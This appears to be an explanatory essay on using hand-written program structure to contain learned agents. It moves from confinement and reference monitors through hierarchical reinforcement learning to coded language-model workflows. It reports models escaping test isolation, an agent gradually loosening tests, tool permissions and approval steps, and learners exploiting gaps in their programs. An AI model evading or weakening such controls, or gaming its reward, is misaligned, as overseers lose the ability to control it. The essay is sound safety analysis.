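# Hand-written program structure as a safety boundary around learned agents

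## Learned policies, the programs around them, and what counts as containment

Many AI systems combine a component trained on data with a hand-written program. The learned component chooses what to do next, while the program supplies its inputs, carries out its choices and may block some of them. Customer-service assistants, coding agents and some robot controllers work this way. Engineers often rely on the program for safety because they can read it, test it and sometimes prove things about it, and they can do much less of that with a neural network. Whether the program deserves this trust depends on whether it limits what the learned component can bring about or only changes what that component usually does.

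The problem is older than language models. In the 1990s, reinforcement learning researchers wrote programs with gaps for a learner to fill, such as hierarchical abstract machines. Computer-security researchers asked in the early 1970s how to run untrusted programs, and most current work on containing language-model agents borrows from theirs.

### Policies and reinforcement learning

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it observes. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. When the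 agent observes only part of the state, as is usual outside board games, the policy uses the history of observations instead.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy π to make actions that tend to precede high reward more frequent. The objective is usually to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives earlier rewards more weight. This objective accounts for harm only if the designer included it in R.

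Suppose a shop runs a support agent that can read an order, refund up to $50 per call, and send a message. The state includes the orders, the payments so far, and the conversation. The actions are the three operations with their arguments. If the shop rewards the agent for every complaint it closes, a policy that pays $50 to anyone who complains may score very well. The shop can try to write a better reward. It can also restrict the agent's actions, which requires a program.

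### Language models, tool calls and scaffolds

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context, such as text, to an output. By itself, this function cannot move money or read orders. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that repeatedly call tools on a user's behalf. A tool call is a request by the model that the program run a named function with given arguments, for instance the refund function with an order number and the amount 45. The program parses the request, runs the function or rejects the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Seen from outside, the model in its loop is a policy, which maps observations to actions.

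The ordinary code that does this work is the scaffold, which many authors call a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. One has a complete scaffold of about 100 lines, consisting of a loop, a prompt template, a single tool, a message list, and limits on cost and steps. Others have dozens of tools, permission rules, reviewers that are themselves language models, and restrictions enforced by the operating system. The term "scaffold" covers all of these, so knowing that an agent has one is not enough to judge its safety.

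### Three things that structure can do

A program can narrow the search during learning. With ten possible actions and eight steps, an agent has 10⁸ action sequences to explore. If a programmer fixes most of the steps and leaves three choice points (places where the learned part decides what happens next) with two options each, only eight sequences remain. The support agent, for example, doesn't have to learn by trial and error to read an order before refunding it. This speeds up learning, but we can't infer anything from it about later behaviour unless the policy still has to act through the same program after training ends.

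Structure can also make good behaviour more likely. A scaffold that shows the model the shop's refund rules and asks it to reconsider before paying will probably produce fewer bad refunds. Such effects can be large. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a comparison on 169 software-repair tasks in which one package of scaffold changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. It also cites a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another, although that gap is only about five of the 50 tasks. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a scaffold update can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour even when the model has not changed.

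Safety measurements change in the same way. After its models broke out of their isolation during internal tests in July 2026, OpenAI built a new evaluation of the tendency to attack systems outside the task. According to Gertler and colleagues, the company reported that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold under its production scaffold and system prompt. That reduction is valuable, but it was measured under one set of conditions, and it doesn't limit the harm a model can do in the runs where it still attacks.

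Containment limits the effects a learned part can have, whatever it outputs. Let y be any sequence of outputs from the learned part, and let E(y) be the effects once the program has handled them. A likelihood claim has the form Pr[E(y) is harmful] ≤ ε, where the probability depends on the model, the inputs and whoever is trying to manipulate them. A containment claim is that, for every y, E(y) is not harmful. This claim involves no probability and doesn't refer to the model, so if it is true, it stays true when the model is replaced or an attacker dictates every word the model produces.

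The $50 limit can fall on either side of this line. If it is only a sentence in the model's instructions, it makes large refunds rare. If the refund function rejects any amount above $50 before contacting the payment service, a single refund of $51 is impossible so long as the function works and there is no other route to the money. Gertler and colleagues draw the same distinction, treating guidance that the model reads as context and arguing that mandatory checks need controls outside the model's discretion. Practice seems to be moving toward such controls. Barbaste and colleagues compared successive releases of eight coding agents over one quarter and found that rules of behaviour moved from prompt text into configuration.

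A sufficiently small ε is sometimes as good as a guarantee against accidents, but rarely against an adversary, who picks the inputs and can try again. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a probabilistic check that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. If attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of 300 would get through is about 95%, and a person searching for the weak spot does better than independent guessing.

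### Confinement, the reference monitor and least privilege

The demand for a limit that holds whatever the program does comes from operating systems. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a service program written by someone else. The service might do its job badly. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for that short of certifying the program, though wrong results at least leave the customer with evidence. The service might also leak the data to its owner, which the customer would probably never discover. Preventing such leaks is the confinement problem. Lampson wanted a solution that works for an arbitrary program. A confined program may stop working, but it must be unable to leak. He observed that confinement is a constraint that can be imposed when a program runs, rather than an intrinsic property of the program.

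Most of the note concerns how information can leak from a confined program. Lampson sorted the routes into storage that another program can later read, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which were not intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the machine. Forbidding the service to call any other program would close them, but he thought this quite impractical. His weaker rule, transitivity, requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program be confined too. He proposed that the caller determine everything the service puts into the legitimate and covert channels, and that the supervisor (the core of the operating system) enforce this. Because enforcement may take substantial resources, he also allowed a less demanding option, which is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. The shop cannot eliminate the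 support agent's messages because they are part of the job, but like Lampson's bill, they can carry more information than they should.

A study for the US Air Force had meanwhile described the mechanism that most later designs copy. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a panel's work on the threat from malicious users who have legitimate access to a shared computer and can run their own programs on it. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

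The third requirement has practical consequences, as Anderson's example of a Honeywell computer shows. The computer's hardware kept each program inside its own memory, but the machine suspended this check while most of the operating system ran, so it did not always invoke its monitor. Anyone who replied that the operating system was itself the monitor then had to vouch for 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Testing could not establish that the system was secure either. Anderson wrote that even if the "tiger teams" the military hired to break into its own systems failed, the security of those systems would remain unknown. The security of a language-model agent that has survived a month of red-teaming is likewise unknown.

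*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles drawn from experience. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Least privilege requires every program and user to operate with the fewest permissions the job needs, which limits the damage from an error and reduces the amount of code to audit. Fail-safe defaults require the system to deny access unless it has been permitted. This principle underlies the allowlist, a list of permitted tools, commands or network destinations; the program refuses anything not on it. Users soon complain about an entry missing from an allowlist, but an omission from a list of forbidden things may go unnoticed.

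Every such design depends on a trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the reference monitor and the security rules in this base, and treats the model as untrusted. Real systems quickly add to this list. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes one runtime for agents, lists the Python interpreter, the storage backend and the human operator when they approve an action among its trusted parts.

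Two problems tend to undermine this arrangement in practice. The first is that designers put a model back inside the trusted base, for example by having a second language model judge whether the first one's tool calls are safe. As Christodorescu and colleagues stress, the guarantee then becomes statistical again. The second is the amount of code. The coding agents in Barbaste and colleagues' study total roughly four million lines. Most of that code has nothing to do with security, but unless the designers have separated the enforcing part from the rest, an auditor applying Anderson's third requirement has to read all of it.

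### The argument for containment in five premises

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) prove a theorem about agents whose model has a finite list of action types with typed parameters. A function σ takes a proposed action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". If σ is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every action before it runs, then no sequence of model outputs can cause a denied action to run. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from these conditions. Bhattarai and Vu guarantee only that forbidden actions will not happen, and they note that a user with permission to send email can still send something harmful. In the shop example, the theorem rules out a refund of $51 in one call but gives no limit on the total refunded by closing time.

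To get from "denied actions never run" to "the learned part can do no harm", the argument needs five premises:

1. Coverage: every effect of the learned part passes through the program.
2. Adequacy: what the program permits is harmless, singly and in combination.
3. Accuracy: the program's checks work from the true state of the world.
4. Integrity: neither the learned part nor the data it reads can change the checks or what they rely on.
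5. Persistence: the limits survive training and use.

Together, the premises imply that no output from the model can lead to harm. Coverage means that outputs can have effects only through requests that the program allowed. Integrity means that the program applied the rules its designers wrote, and accuracy means that it applied them to the facts as they were. Persistence means that all this was true on every occasion. Adequacy means that nothing those rules allow does harm, even in sequence. If one premise fails, the conclusion no longer follows. The model may still behave well and cause no harm, but the shop is then relying on that good behaviour, which containment was supposed to make unnecessary.

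Coverage fails if the support agent can move money without calling the refund function. If the order-reading tool accepts general database commands and its account can write as well as read, for example, the agent can bypass the $50 check even if the check itself is correct. It is hard to find an interface that every effect must cross and where the effects still have a recognisable meaning. Agents that operate a web browser act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about refunds is hard to state in terms of mouse positions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system that instead enforces its rules on the browser's network messages, because every click that matters to a website produces a message with a recognisable meaning. Lampson's covert channels show that covering every effect is not achievable, so in practice a designer has to name the kinds of effect that matter and claim coverage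 only for those.

The support agent as the shop first set it up fails on adequacy, because forty refunds of $50 would each pass the check but total $2,000. Tools that are harmless separately can also do harm together, as when the agent reads one customer's order and messages the address to another customer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case from a real product, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allowed a network diagnostic command to run without human approval although the command could carry data off the machine. Least privilege helps by reducing the set of permitted actions, but those that remain may still be harmful. The paper concedes that enforcing a rule does not establish that the rule captures what people intended, and it treats verifying that as an open research problem. Anderson's three requirements don't address adequacy either, since they concern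 the guard rather than the rules it is given to enforce.

A cap on the total, say $100 per customer per day, deals with the forty refunds. But while a per-call limit needs only the number in the request, a daily cap also needs a correct running total and a correct idea of who the customer is. If the total stands at $60 and two requests for $40 arrive together, both checks may read $60 and pass, and the shop will have paid out $140. A person with five accounts also gets five caps. Anderson assumed that users were reliably identified and left identification outside the reference monitor. Accuracy fails most directly when the program takes its facts from the learned part, for instance by letting the model fill in the amount already refunded. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends verifying the real state by deterministic means instead, and running the sensitive steps in ordinary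 code.

Integrity concerns the rule itself. If the shop stores the cap in the customer's record, so that staff can raise it for good customers, and a careless form lets customers edit that record, the program will compare the true total with a limit that the customer may have changed. Saltzer and Schroeder saw that finding out whether a person can reach a file also means asking whether that person can change the file's permissions, whether they can change who may change those permissions, and so on. This chain of questions is longer for agents that maintain their own scaffolds. Anthropic announced in *A harness for every task* (June 2026) that Claude can write a new scaffold for the task at hand. When the learned part writes the code that contains a limit, the limit is one of its own outputs, so any containment has to come from a layer it cannot edit. Gertler and colleagues sketch how control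 could be lost gradually. An agent loosens a test, later gives a tool permission to write, and finally switches off the approval step for that tool, though no single change need look like a loss of control.

Persistence requires the other four premises to keep holding over time. All four may hold on the day the shop launches the agent and lapse later without any attack. Staff raise the cap for a holiday sale and forget to lower it. A developer adds a fourth tool for sending vouchers and does not count vouchers towards the total. After a crash, the system restarts in a maintenance mode that skips the checks, the sort of gap Saltzer and Schroeder addressed by extending complete mediation to recovery and maintenance. Gaps can also arise around training: nothing contains an agent that learns on live orders before developers add the limits at launch, and a model trained under the limits loses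 the guarantee if they move it to a product without them.

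## Partial programs in reinforcement learning

A partial program leaves some decisions to a learned part. Around 2000, reinforcement learning researchers developed several languages for writing such programs and proved theorems about what a learner does inside them. They tested the languages in small mazes and grids, where one can determine exactly what a program rules out.

These researchers wanted faster learning. Parr (1998), in *Hierarchical Control and Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, observed that people have general strategies for parking a car or cleaning a house, which they adapt to a new car or house with little effort. He added that engineers are already good at designing controllers for simple movements. He wanted programmers to write such knowledge down and have the agent learn only what was missing. The researchers did not intend their theorems to show whether the written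 part also prevents harm, and the theorems only partly support that use.

### Hierarchical abstract machines

Parr and Russell (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, introduced hierarchical abstract machines, or HAMs. A HAM is a collection of finite-state machines, which are simple programs that are always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state belongs to one of four types:

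- An action state performs an action in the environment.
- A call state runs another machine as a subroutine.
- A choice state offers several possible next states and leaves the selection to the learner.
- A stop state ends the machine and returns control to the machine that called it.

After an action or a call, the next machine state depends on the current machine state and on features of the environment, such as a wall ahead. The programmer can also make this transition random. The programmer decides how much of the agent's behavior a HAM fixes, from a loop around one choice state that offers every action, which restricts nothing, to a finished program with no choice states.

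Parr and Russell tried the method on a maze with about 3,600 states. The agent starts in the top left corner, can move up, down, left or right, and receives a reward of 5 when it reaches the goal. A move succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise the agent moves at a right angle to the direction it chose.

Their HAM for this maze has three levels. At the top level, a choice state selects one of the four directions, excluding any in which a long-range sensor detects a wall. At the middle level, a machine follows the hallway to the next intersection. Whenever it meets an obstacle, a second kind of choice state selects one of four manoeuvres, two that back away and two that follow the wall. The lowest level carries out the manoeuvre. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) gives the details, which Parr supplied. Backing away, for example,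 means one step back and five steps sideways, and the machine attempts all six even if a wall blocks some of them. The learner therefore chooses only directions and manoeuvres, and the program determines the individual steps.

### How the machine and its environment combine

The agent's action in a given square depends on both the square and the agent's position in the program. Parr and Russell therefore combined the environment state and the machine state into a single state. For a Markov decision process M and a HAM H, the states of the induced process H∘M are all pairs [s, m] of an environment state s and a machine state m. When m is an action state, the action changes s according to the transition probabilities of M, and m changes according to the machine's rules. When m is a choice state, the learner's selection changes only m, and there is no reward. The induced process is also a Markov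 decision process, and its optimal policy yields the best policy for M among those consistent with H.

Most of the pairs are irrelevant to learning. Many can never occur, and the agent has only one option whenever the machine is not in a choice state. Parr and Russell proved that these pairs can be deleted, leaving only the choice points. The result is a semi-Markov decision process, in which one decision may take several time steps to play out. Its solution is the best policy consistent with the HAM, and Dietterich calls such a policy hierarchically optimal. It may not be the best policy overall, since the programmer may have excluded that one.

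Deleting states saves a lot of computation. With a complete model of the maze, Parr and Russell needed 4,544 seconds to find the optimal policy by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. On the reduced problem, the same method took 185 seconds. Building the reduced problem took another 866 seconds with code they described as poorly optimised, so the total was still less than a quarter of the original time. The comparison slightly favours the HAM, because the faster run found a good policy rather than the optimal one.

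### Learning inside a machine

An agent usually has no model of its environment and has to learn from experience. Q-learning, the standard method for small problems, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. The entry estimates the discounted reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Parr and Russell's variant, HAMQ-learning, keeps entries only for choice points, in the form Q([s, m], a), where a is one of the options available at the choice state m.

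Several steps may pass between two choice points, so the agent keeps two running quantities, the reward ρ collected since the last choice and the discount δ accumulated since then. They start at ρ = 0 and δ = 1. After each step in the environment with reward r and discount factor γ, the agent sets

ρ ← ρ + δr, and then δ ← γδ.

When it arrives at a new choice point [t, n], it updates the entry for its previous choice:

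Q([s, m], a) ← Q([s, m], a) + α(ρ + δV([t, n]) − Q([s, m], a)).

Here V([t, n]) is the highest Q value among the options at the new choice point, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the old entry is 2, the machine takes three steps without reward, and the best option at the next choice point has value 4. With the maze's discount factor of 0.999, δ is about 0.997, so the estimate from this experience is about 3.99. With α = 0.5, the entry rises to about 2.99. The agent then resets ρ and δ.

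Parr and Russell proved that, for any finite Markov decision process and any HAM, HAMQ-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal option at every choice point, given suitable exploration and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable speed. In the maze, ordinary Q-learning needed 9,000,000 steps to match the performance HAMQ-learning reached after 270,000, and after 20,000,000 steps it still had not matched HAMQ-learning's final performance. These figures are averages over ten runs on one maze. Parr and Russell attribute the gain to the knowledge in the HAM and note that known refinements would have sped up both methods.

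Convergence results concern the best policy that the program allows, whereas a containment claim has to cover every policy it allows and hold during learning too. This difference matters because convergence depends on exploration. Dietterich explains that the usual convergence proofs for Q-learning require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Within a HAM, the corresponding assumption is that the learner keeps trying every option at every choice point it can reach. If one of those options is harmful, a learner that meets this assumption will take it.

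### From machines to programs

Finite-state machines are a clumsy language for large tasks. If a robot has to clean its camera lens whenever it gets dirty, a HAM programmer must insert that test after every state of every machine. *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2000) extended HAMs with features from ordinary programming languages. Subroutines can take parameters, so one walking routine serves all four directions. Memory variables carry information from one part of the program to another. An interrupt suspends the current activity, runs another routine and then resumes the activity, while an abort abandons it.

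They used these features in a simulated building with 38,400 states, where a robot delivers mail and patrols for extra rewards. The robot's program interrupts its current task to clean the lens and aborts the task when the battery runs low. It has 9 machines, while an equivalent HAM has 63. The theorems on the induced process and on convergence still hold. The learner has to estimate 15,800 Q values, compared with 307,200 for ordinary Q-learning.

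Interrupts and aborts resemble safety mechanisms, since they take control away from the learned part under conditions that the programmer chose. But they guarantee only that the robot will turn to another task. A robot that abandons its patrol on a low battery still has to reach the charger. The program also leaves the robot's speed to the learner, and moving fast in this building raises the risk of a collision. Andre and Russell also tested a more complete program in which speed was the only open decision. The number of choice points can be a misleading measure of how much harm the learner can do, since the learner in this version still makes the decision that governs collisions.

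The next step was to embed the same idea in a full programming language. The result, ALisp, is essentially the language Lisp with added constructs for unspecified choices, as Andre and Russell (2002) describe it in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, give a complete ALisp program for a taxi that serves passengers on a grid. Condensed into pseudocode, it looks like this:

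```
repeat until the episode ends:
    p = CHOOSE(one of the waiting passengers)
    navigate(where p is waiting);     pick up
    navigate(where p wants to go);    drop off

navigate(place):
    while the taxi is not at place:
        move(CHOOSE(north, south, east, west))
```

The program has two kinds of choice point: which passenger to choose and which direction to take for each move. The joint state combines the state of the grid with the program's current line, memory and stack of unfinished subroutine calls. The learner must find a completion, which is a rule for making each choice based on the joint state.

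This program does restrict an outcome. In Dietterich's original version of the task, the taxi loses 10 points whenever it tries to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place, and an unrestricted learner discovers this by making the mistake. In the ALisp program, the drop-off command comes after a loop that ends only when the taxi is at the destination, so no completion can drop a passenger off anywhere else. This holds even though moves on this grid sometimes fail, because the loop tests the taxi's position rather than the moves it made. The guarantee depends on the accuracy premise, which here means that the program knows the taxi's true position.

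The program does not guarantee that the passenger arrives, because a completion that drives up and down the same street forever is consistent with it. Marthi and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. The program also does not guarantee that the taxi serves everyone. The learner chooses among the passengers, and its reward depends on their generosity, which varies.

### Options and MAXQ

Two other approaches from the same period resemble HAMs but restrict the learner much less or in a different way. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) proposed options, which are ready-made courses of action. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For instance, an option for docking with a battery charger might start only when the charger is in sight and stop when the robot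 has docked. The agent selects an option, follows it until it stops, and then selects again.

Sutton and colleagues treat each primitive action as a one-step option, and their agent can have these alongside longer options. When it does, the longer options don't restrict it, just as a cap on a refund tool doesn't restrict a support agent that also has its own login to the payment service. Every sequence of actions is still available, so the best achievable value in every state is the same as without the longer options. They can still speed up learning, as they did in most of the experiments. If the designer removes the primitive actions, the remaining options do limit the agent, and the best achievable value may fall.

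Dietterich's MAXQ method divides a task into subtasks. Each subtask has a condition for ending, a list of the actions and lower subtasks it may use, and an artificial reward that ranks the states in which it can end. In the taxi task, for example, the navigation subtask may use the four moves but not the pick-up action. Unlike a HAM, MAXQ prescribes no steps within a subtask.

The two methods also define success differently. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best one consistent with the whole program. MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask is optimal by its own standard, given the policies of the subtasks below it, regardless of what happens after it ends. Dietterich illustrates this with a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room. The goal is two steps from the upper door and six from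 the lower one. A robot trained to leave by the shortest path uses the nearer door, even when a slightly longer walk to the upper door would save steps overall. Setting the artificial rewards for the doors to −2 and −6 fixes this, but the programmer has to know those values in advance.

Marthi and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the value of a choice into Qr + Qc + Qe, where Qr is the expected reward while carrying out the choice, Qc the reward from then until the current subroutine ends, and Qe all the reward after that. ALisp's method learns all three terms, while MAXQ omits Qe. In their taxi experiment, the recursively optimal learner ended up performing slightly worse. It accepted generous passengers bound for remote places too often, because the subroutine that chose the passenger did not account for where the taxi would be afterwards.

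Dietterich accepted this loss because a subtask that ignores its context can also ignore most of the state, which makes learning much faster, and because other parts of the program can reuse it. But the omitted term often includes the harm that matters for safety. Training a support agent's "close the complaint" subroutine in this way would give it no incentive to avoid a refund that causes trouble the following week. A hierarchically optimal policy would take that trouble into account, but only if the designer had included it in the reward.

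MAXQ also shows that the hand-written part can cause faults. Dietterich found it easy to make mistakes in the conditions for ending a subtask. If the second room's subtask counts as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room, the robot learns to leave by the nearest door whenever that door is closer than the goal. It then walks back and forth between the rooms forever. Dietterich warns that such errors can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

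### Restricting actions and restricting outcomes

In a simulated maze, coverage and integrity hold by construction, because the agent affects the world only through the HAM's action states and cannot edit the HAM. The maze therefore tests only adequacy, the premise that whatever the program permits is harmless.

Parr and Russell's simplest example is a machine that repeatedly chooses "right or down". They say this removes from consideration every policy that goes up or left. If moves always succeeded, it would also contain the agent, which could never reach a square above or to the left of its starting point, whatever the learner chose.

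But 20% of moves in their maze go sideways. According to Dietterich's description, the slips divide evenly, so a move to the right takes the agent up 10% of the time and down 10% of the time. In open space, 20 moves to the right have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of including at least one upward slip, although the agent never chooses "up". Downward moves slip to the left 10% of the time, so under any policy, 20 permitted moves in open space have the same chance of including at least one slip in an excluded direction. The theorem remains true because it covers only the actions that the agent selects, not where the agent ends up.

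A learner can also exploit the slips. Moves into a wall have no effect in this maze, so an agent with a wall on its right can keep choosing "right". It stays put 80% of the time and otherwise slips up or down with equal probability. Starting at the bottom of an unobstructed wall 12 squares high, the height of one block of the maze, it reaches the top after 660 moves on average. If the reward at the top is large enough, the best policy consistent with "right or down" may be to climb.

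Sutton and colleagues observed something similar with an agent that moved through four rooms, where one in three moves went in a direction it had not chosen. In one test, the goal lay in the middle of a room, but the agent could use only options that led to the hallways between rooms. It still learned to collect the reward by running between hallways and sometimes reaching the goal by chance on the way, though it did worse in the long run than agents with access to primitive actions.

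Removing actions can even make an agent less safe. Suppose one square of Parr and Russell's maze is an open stairwell. An agent next to it can be sure of staying out only by choosing the action that points directly away, because every other action either aims at the stairwell or can slip into it. The machine permits the safe action when the stairwell is above the agent ("down") but forbids it when the stairwell is to the right ("left"). In the second case, the least risky permitted action is "down", which still ends in the stairwell 10% of the time.

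To restrict outcomes, a designer has to know which states can follow from each action. Containment requires that no sequence of permitted choices has a positive probability of reaching a harmful state. Parr and Russell's construction already does most of the calculation needed to check this, since it identifies the pairs of environment and machine states that can occur and discards the rest to save time. A designer could check the remaining pairs for harmful states, but this requires a model of the environment, or at least a reliable list of possible transitions. HAMQ-learning is attractive because it works without a model, so the most practical method for learning lacks the information needed for a safety argument. Shields, which block or replace actions that would break a formal rule, usually depend on a model of the environment too.

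A program can permit more than its author expected even when it contains no slips. Andre and Russell wrote their mail robot's program assuming that the robot would patrol four locations whenever it had no mail to deliver. The robot learned to wait in the mail room instead, because the rewards they had set penalized late deliveries. The program allowed this. Its patrol routine called the navigation routine with a destination, the navigation routine left the route to the learner, and the learner chose moves that kept the robot where it was. The programmers had assumed that "navigate to A" meant the robot would arrive at A, but the code didn't enforce that.

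The robot's behaviour was harmless and earned more reward than the intended patrol, but it would have been a serious failure if the patrol had been meant to look for fires. A support agent could use a gap in its program in the same way. If the scaffold lets it ask follow-up questions before deciding on a refund, and the shop counts an abandoned complaint as closed, the agent may learn to ask questions until the customer gives up. Andre and Russell tightened their program to prevent loitering, and the robot then patrolled as intended but earned less reward. They suggest that the designer repeatedly examine the learned behaviour and adjust the program. This is sensible debugging, but it finds a gap only after the learner has used it, which is too late if the first use does serious harm.

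### When the program does not last

Any limit that a partial program provides also lasts only while the agent runs inside it. A HAM has an unintended advantage here because its learned values are defined only at the machine's choice points, so the policy is undefined without the machine. Dietterich lists this as a drawback because it prevents the agent from improving on the hierarchy after training.

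MAXQ does allow such improvement. One of Dietterich's methods uses the values learned within the hierarchy to choose the primitive action that looks best in each state. The new policy is better in at least one state unless the old one was already optimal, but he notes that it is very unlikely to still respect the hierarchy. A second method keeps the hierarchy but reconsiders the whole chain of subtasks after every step, so a subtask may be interrupted before it finishes. This method reached optimal performance in one version of the taxi task. Discarding the structure after training clearly benefits someone who wants speed, but it breaks the persistence premise for someone who relied on the structure to exclude certain behaviour, even without an attack or a mistake.

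Later research leaves more of the structure to the learner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, treats HAMs and MAXQ as historically important, then covers the option-critic architecture, in which the agent learns both what its options do and when they stop. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical methods, describes work in which search procedures or large pretrained models write the program itself. Such a program can perform its task well, but it limits the learner only if someone other than the learner checks it and keeps it from changing. The overview also covers methods that convert a trained neural policy into a short program or a decision tree. An engineer can verify the result before it runs, and it can run without the neural network.

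## Language models inside fixed workflows

A language model can make the open decisions in a partial program without any training on that program. An ALisp learner needed many trial runs to find the best choice, whereas a programmer today can describe the options in a sentence and ask the model to pick one. This makes partial programs practical for customer service, office procedures and software repair, where there is rarely a simulator to train in.

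Replacing the reinforcement learner with a language model also affects the limits a program imposes. A reinforcement learner could return only one of the listed options, whereas a language model returns text that the scaffold has to turn into a choice. A policy learned inside a hierarchical abstract machine is also undefined without the machine, but a language model works just as well without the program around it.

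### From coded workflow to open loop

In a workflow, ordinary code determines which steps run and calls the model at set points. In an open loop, the model chooses every step, including when to stop, and the scaffold carries out its tool calls. Built as a workflow, the shop's support agent might read the order, have the model label the complaint as refund, replacement, rejection or human review, and run the matching branch. Built as an open loop, the same model would receive the complaint and a set of tools.

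Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *FLOWAGENT*, call the two ends of this range rule-based and prompt-based agents. Let G be the graph of steps that make up the workflow, H the history so far, and v the current step. A rule-based agent picks its next action a by

a ← Mᵛ(φᵛ(H), ψᵛ(G)),

where Mᵛ is the model assigned to step v, φᵛ(H) is the part of the history that the program shows it, and ψᵛ(G) is the part of the graph that it can reach from there. A prompt-based agent uses a ← M(H, G′), where G′ is the workflow written out as text. The model may follow this text closely, but no code enforces it, so it supports only a likelihood claim.

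Rule-based agents handle unexpected requests poorly. If a patient interrupts a hospital booking to ask about a symptom, the programmer must have provided a path from that step to an answer and back. Shi and colleagues' system, FlowAgent, lets the model choose the steps but attaches preconditions to them. Code first shows the model which steps it cannot take yet, then rejects a forbidden step if the model proposes one anyway. For example, the model cannot report a booking's result until it has called the booking function.

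With GPT-4o, FlowAgent achieved the user's main goal in 67.7% of simulated conversations on an in-house dataset, against 62.5% for the best prompt-based agent. When simulated users changed their minds, skipped steps or dodged questions, the figures were 32.0% and 18.2%. Shi and colleagues did not test a rule-based agent, so they did not measure how much performance is lost under full control. In a separate comparison, removing the hard checks lowered success by less than two points on two of three datasets and halved it on the third. Success rates are a poor measure of such checks, since their purpose is to make certain failures impossible. FlowAgent's checks control the order of steps, not what the model writes. In the published example, the step for answering off-script questions has no precondition, so a model could use it to announce a booking that never happened.

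Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that code should control the workflow. If the task is to summarise eight web pages, a three-line loop visits each page once, while a model in charge of the loop may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early. A better model makes fewer such mistakes, but they still accumulate over a long task. Their computer-use agent completed 86.8% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, with a limit of 15 steps. The public leaderboard lists the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. That result came from a different agent, so the coded loop may not account for the whole gain. Qi and colleagues accept that open-ended research may go better with the model in charge.

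Qi and colleagues fix the sequence of steps but let the model use any tool it needs within a step, which weakens the sequence as a limit on the model. Suppose the shop's program always runs "read the order", "decide" and "pay" in that sequence. If the model can call the payment service during "decide", the fixed sequence doesn't limit how much the model can spend.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives more of the control to code. Its controller sends every message that the task's state determines and calls the language model only when the state leaves the reply open, as when a customer goes off-script. In one example conversation, the controller never called the model. The developers can also replace those calls with a fixed request for more information, so the language model makes no choices.

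### Dividing the decisions between code and model

*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) converts written procedures into artifact-driven workflows. An artifact is a named intermediate result, such as a patient's risk score. Each step declares which artifacts it reads and writes. A language model carries out the step, and a fixed Python script checks the result and picks the next step.

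One healthcare procedure assigns patients to complex care if they have a high risk score or recent acute treatment. A model working from the written procedure may read "or" as "and", or rely on the doctor's referral message instead of the treatment record. When the procedure is converted to a script, the script applies the "or", and the model that assesses eligibility for complex care never receives the referral message. Models still produce the risk score and other artifacts that the script combines, so accuracy still depends on them.

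Xu and colleagues tested the method on 488 cases from 11 procedures. Averaged over three models, it raised the share of cases resolved by 28 percentage points compared with giving the model the original text. On the healthcare procedure, the chance that ten repeated runs would all be correct rose from 16% to about 72%. On warehouse inspections, however, one model resolved 80% of cases from the original text and 50% from the converted workflow.

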